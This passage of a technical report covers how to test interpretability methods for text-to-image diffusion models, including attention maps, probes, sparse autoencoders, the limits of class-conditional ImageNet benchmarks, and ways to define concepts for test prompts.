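# How to test whether interpretability methods for text-to-image models are useful

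## How text-to-image generators work and what interpretability methods say about them

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The generators whose internals researchers study most often are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens during those steps, such as which word of the prompt affected which part of the picture, or which part of the network makes the result look like a watercolour. These explanations are easier to produce than to check. A convincing explanation may be false, and even a true one may have no practical use. How to test an explanation depends on what it claims, and to understand the claim, readers need to know roughly how the generators work.

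### From noise to image

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling pictures. Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, a systematic review of the field, give the standard recipe. The trainer mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from about 1 to about 0 as the step number $t$ rises. When it is 0.25, for example, the mixture is half the image plus 0.87 times the noise. The network receives only the mixture and the step number, and learns to predict the noise. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise.

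Generation runs the other way. The program draws pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, subtracts a share of the prediction and repeats with the slightly cleaner result. The number of repetitions varies a good deal: 50 in the experiments of Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, 28 in those of Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, and only four in those of Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*. (Some newer generators predict a direction of travel from noise to image instead of the noise itself, which makes little difference here.)

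At any step, we can also estimate the finished picture by replacing the real noise in the equation above with the predicted noise and solving for $x_0$. Early estimates are blurry, but they are still a useful baseline, because an explanation that draws on the network's internals should reveal more than a person could learn by looking at the blurry picture.

Most current generators do all this on a compressed version of the image, the latent, which a separate decoder then expands into pixels. The denoising network comes in two main designs. A U-Net shrinks the grid of image positions through successive layers and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts between the two halves. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches, keeps one vector for each patch, and updates all the vectors through a long stack of blocks. The network's activations are the numbers inside it at a given layer, image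 position and denoising step. The FLUX.1 generator that Mazur and colleagues study has 57 blocks and, at their resolution, 1,024 image positions, so generating one picture in four steps produces more than 230,000 activation vectors for the image positions alone.

### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each, taking the surrounding words into account. The denoising network uses these vectors through attention. For each image position, it computes a weight for every token, with the weights adding up to one, and uses the weighted average of the tokens' vectors to update that position. In cross-attention, the weights cover only the text tokens. In joint attention, which many newer transformers use, text and image form one sequence and every position can draw on every other, so the text vectors also change as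 the image takes shape.

One further trick strengthens the prompt's hold. In classifier-free guidance the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference by a factor $\omega$:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, c) + \omega\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

So each step produces two sets of activations, and researchers have to choose which to explain. Tinaz and colleagues collected both and concentrated on those computed with the prompt.

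The meaning of a phrase in a prompt is usually carried by only one or two of its tokens. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, found this by replacing chosen token vectors with the vectors of empty padding before generation. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" was enough to produce the bridge. On 339 prompts they removed all the tokens that could not produce their phrase alone, and at least 98% of the images that had matched the prompt before still matched it. A token's vector can also pick up meaning from other words in the prompt. In "a pool by a table", for example, the vector for "pool" produces a billiard table. Explaining an image word by word may therefore rely on units that the network does not use.

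A class label enters the network more simply than a prompt does. In class-conditional generation, the user picks one entry from a fixed list, usually the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, and the network looks up one learned vector for that entry. This vector typically rescales and shifts the activations throughout the network, much as the step number does. Many of the explanations discussed below are about parts of a prompt that a class label lacks, such as words to match with image regions, adjectives that might attach to the wrong noun, and relations like "left of".

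Looking inside a generator requires its weights, so the research concentrates on models anyone can download. Beyond the examples already mentioned, *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo et al., 2025) uses PixArt, and *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses fast versions of SANA and PixArt. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses Qwen-Image, whose text encoder is a full vision-language chat model.

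| Generator | Network | Text encoder | Route of the text | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | U-Net | CLIP | cross-attention | Tinaz and colleagues |
| SDXL-Turbo | U-Net | CLIP | cross-attention | Kaplan and colleagues |
| PixArt | transformer | T5 | cross-attention | Huang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
| SANA | transformer | Gemma | cross-attention | Kaplan and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
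| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | transformer | CLIP and T5 | joint attention | Yamamoto and colleagues; Mazur and colleagues |
| FLUX.1 | transformer | T5, with a CLIP summary vector | joint attention | Kaplan and colleagues; Mazur and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image | transformer | Qwen2.5-VL | joint attention | Li and colleagues |

### What the explanations claim

The oldest kind of explanation for these models is a map meant to show which parts of the image each prompt word affected. The best-known method, DAAM, adds up the attention weights that each image position gave to a word, over layers and steps, and draws the totals as a heat map. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses such maps as evidence about how the text spreads over the image, but warns that they are not true outlines of objects. A deeper concern is that an attention weight measures how much of a token's vector is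 mixed in at an image position, not whether the picture would have come out differently without it.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property of the image, such as its depth or the position of an object, from the activations at a certain layer and step. Probes are used to show that the property can be read off those activations, but a probe that predicts well may have learned to detect something else. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) trained a classifier to predict the spatial relation between two objects from their attention maps. The paper then took an image of a dog to the left of a cat and recovered attention maps for it under a false prompt, which put the dog above the cat. The classifier answered "above" because it had learned to recover the relation in the prompt, regardless of the image's actual layout.

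Yamamoto and colleagues replace the many small classifiers with one language model that answers open-ended questions about activations. A converter compresses the activations into 64 vectors and inserts them into the language model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, in place of words. The researchers trained it on about 2.5 million question-and-answer pairs from 500,000 generated images. As the dog-and-cat case shows, the choice of questions matters. If the prompt mentions a bicycle, a correct answer about the bicycle may come from traces of the prompt alone. So half of the 6,000 test questions concern things that the prompt left open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was just "capital letter a". On both halves, the Llama model beat a somewhat larger vision-language model that looked at the generator's blurry guess at the image from the same step. The Llama model did badly when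 the researchers withheld the activations or shuffled them between images. This is fairly good evidence that the activations contain more about the final image than the blurry guess shows. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent or the model may have failed to extract it. The evidence also comes from only one generator, and a language model judged the answers without anyone checking its verdicts against people's.

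Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) carry a more ambitious claim, that an activation is the sum of a few separate ingredients, each of which stands for something recognisable. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation with only a few of them. In the version that Tinaz and colleagues use, for an activation $h$ with $d$ numbers:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b))\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

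ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and $b$ is a learned offset. Each column $f_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training makes the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ small. The dictionary has many more features than $h$ has dimensions, because networks are thought to represent more concepts in an activation than it has dimensions. Huang and colleagues use dictionaries with up to 73,728 features.

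As a made-up example, let $h = (-0.2,\ 2,\ 3)$, let $b$ be zero and $k$ be 2, and take four features with directions $f_1=(1,0,0)$, $f_2=(0,1,0)$, $f_3=(0,0,1)$ and $f_4=(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction, which gives −0.2, 2, 3 and 1.48. ReLU sets the first value to zero and TopK sets the last to zero, which leaves $z=(0,2,3,0)$. The reconstruction is $\hat h=(0,2,3)$, with a squared error of 0.04. If $f_2$ is usually active on foliage and $f_3$ on sky, the explanation of this image position is "foliage, strength 2; sky, strength 3".

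Researchers also use features for steering, which means changing activations during generation to produce a chosen change in the image. Suppose $f_4$ is usually active on rust, and we add 1.5 times $f_4$ to $h$ to get $(0.7,\ 3.2,\ 3)$. Encoding this again gives the four measurements 0.7, 3.2, 3 and 2.98. The top two are still foliage and sky, so rust does not register, even though the edit was meant to add it, and foliage has become stronger. Real dictionaries need not behave this badly, but the equations allow it. Xu and colleagues therefore insist that interpreting a feature does not establish that one can control generation with it.

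The equations also don't supply the words "foliage" and "sky", so researchers have to find them. Tinaz and colleagues ran object detectors and segmentation models over generated images and named a feature after an object if the two overlapped enough. Xu and colleagues collected the 64 image patches, each from a different image, on which a feature was most active. With both methods, the label is a separate claim from the reconstruction and can be wrong even where the reconstruction is excellent.

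Localisation methods are used to claim that a particular component (a layer or one of its parallel attention units, called heads) produces a particular attribute. This claim is causal, so it can be tested by intervening on the component. Yamamoto and colleagues generate two images from the same noise with prompts that differ in one respect, such as a red door and a blue door. They use gradients to estimate how much each of 1,375 components contributes to the difference, then copy the outputs of the top few from one run into the other and check whether the door changes colour. The attribute has to be chosen first, and a component that affects door colour may also affect nearly everything else. They found that some early blocks scored highly for every attribute they tried.

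A traced circuit is a claim about which features in earlier layers gave rise to a feature in a later layer. SAEs do not show these connections, because a nonlinear sublayer (an MLP) between one layer and the next mixes its inputs. Mazur and colleagues therefore train transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. They then hold the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their values for one prompt and one denoising step. This makes the remaining arithmetic linear, so the input to a chosen feature splits exactly into contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens, image noise, the transcoders' own errors and a constant.

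The graph is exact, but because attention is frozen, it cannot explain why attention went where it did. The researchers also have to prune it heavily before anyone can read it. Each graph explains one feature at one layer, position and step, not a whole image, and takes about 40 minutes to compute on a high-end processor. Mazur and colleagues treat the circuits as candidates and test them by suppressing or amplifying features and looking at the finished image.

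### Faithful, plausible, useful

The field still judges explanations using a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in judging its faithfulness, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful it is and on which inputs. Researchers cannot observe even the degree of faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that all tests of faithfulness are proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different things.

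In this report, an explanation is useful if people or programs do some task better with it than with the best method that doesn't use it. This definition follows *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which argues that interpretability work should guide decisions outside interpretability itself. Under its checklist, the resulting methods should beat standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning. The paper cites a benchmark for steering language models on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods.

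If the interventions by Li and colleagues are right, the more faithful explanation of how Qwen-Image draws an object is the less plausible one. For the prompt "An apple", a natural explanation is that some attention heads keep returning to the word "apple" and carrying its meaning into the image. Some heads do put much of their weight on the prompt's words, but Li and colleagues found that these heads have largely no causal effect on the image. They propose instead that the object's identity travels through formatting markers. The chat model that serves as text encoder wraps every prompt in these fixed markers, and five of them remain after the prompt. They start out with almost no information about the request. When the researchers replaced the markers for 40 prompts with their average over 100 others, the objects hardly changed. Inside the generator, the object's identity passes from the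 words into the image positions in the first block and from there into the markers in the second, and later blocks draw on the markers.

Li and colleagues used the explanation to decide which heads to switch off. Removing a quarter of all heads during the late denoising steps cut joint-attention computation by 20% and lowered the score by 1.4 points on GenEval, a benchmark of whether images contain the requested objects. By the definition above, the explanation is useful for this purpose if ordinary pruning methods do worse for the same reduction in computation. The result is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the object is already in place by the late steps and heads that mattered earlier might no longer matter.

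An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions as a result, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A test of usefulness therefore cannot replace a test of faithfulness, and a tool that passes only the first may fail when it is used for another purpose.

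### How the field evaluates itself

Lakhani and colleagues reviewed 81 studies and identified the lack of standard evaluation protocols as one of the field's gaps. They selected 64 studies from 1,489 records found in a March 2025 search, then added 17 works, mostly by following citations. The gap is their judgement rather than a count, since they do not report how many studies tested their explanations for faithfulness or against a rival method. They do report that evaluation relies heavily on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and the Inception Score, which measures image quality and variety. Neither was designed to assess explanations, and a false heat map would not affect either score because it does not change the generated image.

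The review also reflects a slightly earlier stage of the field. Only four of the studies examined a diffusion transformer, although five of the seven generators in the table above use that design.

Shared software may help with part of the problem. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) combines tools that research groups had been building separately. The toolkit covers localisation by disabling or altering components, several forms of steering, SAE training and editing, and "stitching", which learns to translate activations from one model or component to another. Users write an experiment as a configuration file, and the toolkit records the random seeds, model version and settings, and computes the same scores each time. It does not yet support FLUX-style models.

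Their demonstration suggests why common scores are not enough. They trained an intervention on about 1,000 pairs of prompts to add spectacles to images generated by SDXL-Turbo, and applied it in different parts of the network. For the prompt "A photo of Jack Sparrow", they judged that it worked best in the later, upsampling half of the U-Net. That version had the lowest score for agreement between image and prompt, 0.246 compared with 0.321 without the intervention, while the two less successful versions scored slightly above the unmodified image. The prompt did not mention spectacles. The other logged scores measured how much the images differed from the originals, so none of the scores measured whether the spectacles were present.

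## Why tests on class-conditional ImageNet are not enough

An explanation can do well on class-conditional ImageNet and still be wrong about a text-to-image generator, because most of what a prompt can express has no counterpart in a class label. Each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs has a label, and that label is the only instruction the generator receives, so researchers can often compare an explanation with a known right answer. To test whether an intervention adds spectacles to a picture, they need a judge that can recognise spectacles.

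### The case for ImageNet

Wu, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Representation by Design in Generation*, ran the kind of experiment that ImageNet makes easy. They wanted a diffusion transformer whose activations reveal more about the content of an image, so they gave the network an extra vector that can collect information from all the image positions. This vector is called the class token, but it is not the class label. During training, the network processes two versions of each photograph with different noise. An added loss term pulls the class token from one version towards the token that a slowly updated copy of the network computes from the other. The two versions share the photograph but not the noise, so the token should come to describe the photograph.

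To check, Wu and colleagues froze the trained network and fitted a linear classifier to predict the ImageNet label from its activations. The added loss term raised the classifier's accuracy from 63.5% to 72.9% on the class token, and from 60.0% to 70.1% on the average over image positions. The baseline network had the same architecture, including the extra token, and lacked only the loss term. The researchers withheld the label from the generator while they collected activations, so this classifier, unlike the one in the dog-and-cat case, could not recover the label from the instruction. They trained each network only once and tuned the classifiers on the same validation images they used to report accuracy, but neither is likely to explain a gap of nine points.

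ImageNet also stays the same. Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?* that the large training sets behind most text-to-image models are secret or decaying, so nobody can repeat the training exactly.

Saving compute used to be another good argument for testing only on ImageNet, but it has weakened. In *DiffusionBench*, Leng, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-image models in about 10 hours on 32 high-end processors. For generators that work on latents, the same number of training steps on ImageNet takes about as long.

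### What a label leaves out

Degeorge and colleagues trained text-to-image models on the same ImageNet photographs with two sets of captions. The short captions were "An image of" followed by the class name. A captioning model wrote the long ones, which describe backgrounds, secondary objects, colours and positions. On the GenEval benchmark, one architecture scored 0.11 with the short captions and 0.55 with the long ones, and a second went from 0.17 to 0.55. Some gain was inevitable, since GenEval tests colours and positions that the short captions never mention. But the photographs contained those colours and positions in both cases, and the models could not produce them on request until the captions described them.

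An explanation tested only with class labels has the same gaps. The next few paragraphs give invented examples of claims that could pass tests on ImageNet but fail tests on prompts.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder feature is active on golden retrievers and hardly anything else in ImageNet, so a researcher labels it "golden retriever". The label fits across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But we can ask an open-vocabulary model for a golden retriever made of balloons, or a rug of long golden fur, and may find that the feature responds to the fur. Some requests fall outside any list of classes. For example, Degeorge and colleagues prompted one of their ImageNet-only generators for a creature with a tortoise's body and a giraffe's head, and got a recognisable hybrid. ImageNet has no label for such a picture, so it gives us no right answer for checking an explanation of it.

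An explanation that holds for one object may also fail for combinations of objects. Suppose a few attention heads appear to control colour, because disabling them turns a red fire engine grey. That explanation passes as long as each picture has one main object. Given "a red cube and a blue ball", the same heads may carry both colours, and the explanation then doesn't account for why the cube is the red one. Generators can colour single objects correctly and still fail to match colours to objects when there are two. With long captions, one of Degeorge and colleagues' models scored 0.80 on prompts that give one object a colour, and 0.33 on prompts that give two objects different colours.

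A class label does not specify where an object is, so a probe that finds an object's position in a class-conditional generator cannot have copied it from the label. Its success there therefore would not show whether a probe on a text-to-image model is copying spatial relations from the prompt, as in the dog-and-cat case.

A class label specifies the object and leaves nearly everything else open. A researcher might therefore find that the starting noise determines the background, and confirm it for all 1,000 classes. That finding would fail for the prompt "a golden retriever on a beach", where the text determines the background. Degeorge and colleagues describe a related problem. If the captions never mention grass, the network can learn to treat grass as part of what "golden retriever" means. An explanation that identifies a single component for dog and grass together might then be faithful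 to that network but false of one that learned a separate word for each.

### Which part of the text matters

In a class-conditional generator, the whole instruction is a single class, so it makes little sense to ask which part of it put the dog in the picture. With a text prompt, the main question is often which words produced the dog, and attention weights can be an unreliable way to answer it.

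Li and colleagues, who argue that the formatting markers after the prompt play a large role in Qwen-Image, measured how attention from image positions is distributed. On GenEval's short prompts, the five markers received 19% of this attention, and the words of the prompt received 4.6%. A word-by-word heat map would therefore leave out about three quarters of the attention that goes to the text. With much longer prompts, averaging 82 tokens, the words together received more attention than the markers, but each marker still received about seven times as much as the average word token.

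Attention of this kind might still have no effect on the image, so Li and colleagues intervened on it. They ran the generator once for an apple and once for a banana, and copied the attention inputs of individual heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attended least to the prompt's words, changing 18% of the 1,440 heads was enough to turn the apple into a banana. When they started with the heads that attended most to the words, no banana appeared, and the image drifted towards the kind of generic portrait the model produces for an empty prompt. In another experiment, the apple remained when they cut off the markers' attention to the words, but disappeared within two blocks when they cut off the markers' attention to the image positions.

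These experiments support only the claim that the markers hold part of the object's identity. When Li and colleagues copied only the markers' values from the banana run, the apple soon degraded, but no banana replaced it. They conclude that the words, and especially the image positions, also carry part of the identity. The interventions were also limited to a single denoising step of a shortened version of the model, and mostly to simple objects.

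The finding also holds for FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo, which wrap the prompt in a chat template too. Their template tokens received 92% and 67% of the attention to text, respectively, and the head-copying experiment gave the same result. Class-conditional generators and those with CLIP or T5 encoders have no chat template. So a researcher could correctly show on ImageNet that the heads attending most to the label are the ones that produce the object, then find that the corresponding claim fails on Qwen-Image.

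Text also changes the activations a network computes for the same picture. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) added noise to real photographs, passed them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained a small classifier to name the subject from the activations. They normally left the prompt empty. The supplement compares this with prompts that name the class CLIP had predicted from the photograph, such as "a photo of a Samoyed, a type of pet". The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in per cent, at a low noise level. The bottleneck is the middle of the U-Net, where the grid of image positions is smallest.

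| Photographs | Layer | Empty prompt | Prompt with guessed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | bottleneck | 69.97 | 85.25 |
| Pet breeds | later upsampling layer | 88.61 | 90.68 |
| Aircraft models | bottleneck | 51.76 | 54.88 |
| Aircraft models | later upsampling layer | 65.07 | 63.69 |
| Caltech-101 objects | bottleneck | 87.59 | 91.32 |
| Caltech-101 objects | later upsampling layer | 87.72 | 91.08 |

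In the pets test, the prompt contained CLIP's guess at the breed, which Kim and colleagues call an unfair advantage. The classifier may simply have recovered that guess, so the 15-point gain does not show that the prompt helps the network analyse the photograph. The table does show that a conclusion about layers can depend on the prompt. The later layer beats the bottleneck at telling breeds apart by almost 19 points with an empty prompt, but by only about five with a breed in the prompt.

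A third prompt, "a photo of a pet", is more informative because it was the same for every photograph and so could not reveal the breed. It lowered accuracy by about 3.1 points compared with the empty prompt, at both noise levels that Kim and colleagues tried. The effect is small and was measured on one dataset and one layer, but it suggests that features learned from activations with an empty prompt, as theirs were, may describe the network less well when the prompt contains text.

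### Do ImageNet rankings carry over?

Despite these gaps, ImageNet could still help researchers choose methods if the best method there were usually the best on text prompts. They could then compare methods on ImageNet and test only the best one on prompts. There is no evidence on whether this holds for interpretability methods, but Leng and colleagues collected such evidence for the generators themselves.

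Their training framework, NanoGen, uses one transformer design for both tasks. To switch from ImageNet to text, a researcher changes the dataset and the part that prepares the instruction. On ImageNet the network receives 8 tokens for the class, and for text-to-image generation it receives 256 tokens from a frozen language model. The researchers trained 21 latent diffusion models on each task, each with about 615 million parameters. The models differ mainly in how they compress images into latents.

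For ImageNet, Leng and colleagues scored the models by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, one passes a large set of generated images and a set of real ones through Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and records a vector of its internal activations for each image. One then takes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the vectors in each set:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

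Here $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. If each vector were a single number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real images had mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the generated ones had mean 6 and standard deviation 1, the FID would be $(5 - 6)^2 + (2 - 1)^2 = 2$. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

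FID pools all the images, so it cannot detect whether each image matches its instruction. If a generator drew dogs when asked for cats and cats when asked for dogs, its FID would stay the same as long as it drew equal numbers of each. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) collects other criticisms from the literature. FID sometimes agrees poorly with human judgement. It is also sensitive to how closely the generated images match ImageNet's mix of classes, which makes it poorly suited to images generated from arbitrary prompts.

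Leng and colleagues compared each model's ImageNet FID with its scores on three text-to-image benchmarks. The Pearson correlations were −0.377 for GenAIBench, −0.555 for GenEval and −0.580 for DPG-Bench. A lower FID is better, so the negative correlations mean that models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on the text-to-image benchmarks. The relationship is moderate, with ImageNet FID accounting for between 14% and 34% of the variance in the benchmark scores (the squared correlations).

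The FID and GenEval rankings agree only moderately, so a model can rank much higher on one than on the other. The model that uses the SD3.5 autoencoder ranked 17th of the 21 on FID and fifth on GenEval. One that uses the SpatialPE-L image encoder ranked tenth on FID and last on GenEval.

The correlations are rough. If we treat the 21 models as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the GenEval figure runs from about −0.80 to −0.16. Dropping SpatialPE-L alone would move that figure from −0.56 to −0.71. Leng and colleagues also left out models that work directly on pixels and models that generate in one or two steps. These did worse on both tasks, so including them would have raised the agreement. Broad families of methods rank in much the same order on ImageNet and on text, and Leng and colleagues say that ImageNet remains useful. The training images also differ between the two tasks,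 so we can't attribute the disagreement to text alone.

All these scores measure image quality or how well images match the prompt. None evaluates an explanation, so the study applies to interpretability only by analogy. If explanations behave similarly, ImageNet could help rule out methods that barely work, but it would be a poor guide to choosing between two good ones.

Wu and colleagues also tried their new loss term on a text-to-image model, training a transformer on a million image–text pairs with and without it. FID improved from 2.52 to 2.37, while the CLIP score, which measures agreement between image and prompt, hardly changed. On ImageNet, FID had become slightly worse, from 5.12 to 5.26. They did not fit classifiers to the text-to-image model's activations, so their evidence that the loss term makes activations more informative comes entirely from networks trained on ImageNet labels.

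They acknowledge in their limitations section that their evaluation of representations focuses on class-conditional ImageNet training, that testing the text-to-image models' features would help to show how general the gains are, and that results on compositional benchmarks were mixed. Their attention maps also come from selected ImageNet examples, in which the improved network's class token attends more to regions that help identify the object, such as an animal's muzzle. That is encouraging for recognising one labelled object. But it doesn't show whether the text-to-image version's activations would reveal which of two objects is red, and ImageNet labels can't be used to test that.

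### A matched experiment

No published study appears to have run the same interpretability methods on two generators that differ only in whether they take labels or text, though two studies come fairly close.

Kim and colleagues trained the same kind of sparse autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which takes text, and on DiT, a transformer that takes ImageNet labels. For each feature, they found the ten pet photographs that activated it most and computed the standard deviation of their breed numbers, so a lower value should mean a purer feature. The best layer scored 8.59 for Stable Diffusion and 9.05 for DiT. The measure is crude because it treats breeds 3 and 30 as further apart than breeds 3 and 4. They also found features for similar poses and compositions in Stable Diffusion but not in DiT, and suggest this is because one is a U-Net and the other a transformer. That may be right, but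 the two models also differ in their training images and in whether they take text or labels, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

*Opening the Black Box of Classifier-Free Guidance via Information Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same analysis of guidance to class-conditional and text-to-image models. It also uses different networks for the two tasks, and its results are scores for the images, such as FID.

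NanoGen makes a cleaner comparison possible. What follows is a proposal. Researchers would train its transformer once with 8 class tokens and once with 256 text tokens, run the same interpretability methods on both, and compare the rankings. In NanoGen's standard settings, however, the switch to text also brings in new training images. Two intermediate versions, based on the captions of Degeorge and colleagues, would separate the causes:

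| Version | Training images | Instruction | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | ImageNet | class label, 8 tokens | |
| Class name | ImageNet | "An image of" and the class name, 256 tokens | text encoder and number of tokens |
| Caption | ImageNet | long caption, 256 tokens | information in the text |
| General | general captioned images | caption, 256 tokens | images and their captions |

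*Pristine Models* (2026) describes how to generate long captions by giving a Gemini model each ImageNet photograph with its class label and asking for about forty words that use the label to name the main subject. These captions keep the known label and add details that the label lacks.

The methods would have to explain things that all four versions can draw, such as a set of ImageNet classes, the colour of the main object and the type of background. The researchers would use each method to find the components that seem to produce, say, a grassy background. They would disable those components and, in a separate run, an equal number chosen at random. A judge would record how often the grass disappeared while the object stayed. A method's score would be how much more often this happened with its components than with the random ones.

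Five methods would be too few, because two unrelated rankings of five have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly or differing only by one swap of neighbours. A dozen or more would be better, and could include the same method with different settings. The researchers should also train each version at least three times from different random starts. If the methods' order changes between two copies of the label version, a change between the label and caption versions is little evidence that captions made the difference. Twelve training runs at roughly 320 processor-hours each would take about 3,800 hours, not counting the interpretability work.

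Differences in image quality could confound the result. In Degeorge and colleagues' experiments, one design had an FID of 20.1 with class-name captions and 6.3 with long ones. They give about 9 as typical for class-conditional models of that size. The class-name version may therefore generate much worse images, and that alone might change how the methods rank. Comparing the versions at points in training where their FIDs are similar would help.

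If the rankings agree across all four versions about as well as they do between copies of one version, researchers could screen methods on ImageNet for concepts like these and test only the best candidates with prompts. If the rankings change between the label and class-name versions, the way the instruction enters the network is enough to change them. If they change only with long captions, that would suggest the content of the text is responsible.

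One reservation is that the label version of NanoGen would be an unusual ImageNet model, because it takes in the class as tokens, whereas most class-conditional generators use the class to rescale activations. Also, no result could show that ImageNet is a good test of claims about relations, or about which object has which colour, because a class label can't specify a red cube to the left of a blue ball.

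## Defining the concepts and building the test prompts

ImageNet photographs come with labels, but images generated from free-text prompts have none until someone decides what counts as showing a concept. That decision can change whether an explanation is judged correct. Suppose a researcher prompts a generator for "a red mug", gets a blue one, and finds that a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "red" is active on it. The feature is right if "red" means what the prompt requested, but wrong if it means what the picture shows.

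### Five ways to define a concept

The simplest way to define a concept is by a word in the prompt. Every image made from a prompt containing "red" then counts as red, and nobody has to look at the pictures. Some of these labels will be wrong, because models don't always draw what the prompt requests. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), people checked images against prompts built at random from a short list of objects, colours, materials, patterns, relations and counts. FLUX.1-dev drew the requested attributes correctly 68.3% of the time, so nearly a third of its attribute labels would have been false. Qwen-Image was correct 85.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 91.4%. Some prompts were unusual, such as a metal flamingo, so errors may be rarer on ordinary requests.

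Labels taken from the prompt also leave out details the generator adds on its own. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of "a wedding cake", which may always come out tall, tiered and white. A feature that correctly detects white would be active on all of those cakes, but each activation would count as a mistake because the prompt doesn't mention white.

A judge who looks at the picture would call the mug blue, but the result then depends on the judge's accuracy. The original GenEval benchmark uses an object detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Kamath and colleagues show that it recognised a dining table drawn by a 2022 generator but mistook a correctly drawn one from 2025 for a bench. The wording of the question matters too. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) crops each object out of the image and has a model answer questions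 like "What color is the dress?", which do not give away the expected answer. Even so, scores from the whole procedure correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.222), so people should check a sample of any automatic judge's answers.

When a claim concerns a place in the image, researchers can define the concept by a masked region. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) generated pictures of 20 kinds of object and used a segmentation model, SAM 3, to outline the object in each. Activations inside the outline count as examples of the concept, and those outside count as counterexamples. Both come from the same picture, so they share its prompt, style and background. But if SAM 3 misses a horse, every position in that picture becomes a counterexample, including those on the horse. An outline also can't separate properties that cover the same area, such as a mug's being red, being ceramic and having a handle.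 Relations such as "left of" can't be outlined.

Two paired prompts, such as "a red mug" and "a blue mug", can differ in only one property while the images they produce also differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues added an attribute to a prompt, or changed one, and regenerated the image from the same starting noise. Depending on the generator, this changed the area outside the object two to five times as much as keeping the prompt and editing the activations inside the object's outline. A difference in activations between the two runs may therefore reflect the background. If both prompts produce blue mugs, the difference comes only from the words.

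The last option is to use images that people have already labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used COCO, which labels 80 kinds of object, and CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes. In one of their examples, three of the four photographs that most strongly activated the features matched to "orange upperparts" lacked that label because the orange was on the birds' undersides, so the features had detected the colour but not its location. The labels themselves can be wrong, as they were for at least one photograph in the "striped breast" example. Annotated collections also have a fixed vocabulary, and newly generated images have no annotations.

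For most tests of a text-to-image generator, a concept is best defined by whether a judge whose accuracy has been checked sees it in the finished image. If researchers record the prompt's wording separately, they can find images that lack a requested concept or show one that wasn't requested. These images are the most valuable because only they can distinguish a feature that tracks the prompt from one that tracks the picture.

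### Requested, left open, contradicted

Disagreements will be rare if every prompt either requests the concept or is unrelated to it, so the test prompts need to cover three conditions.

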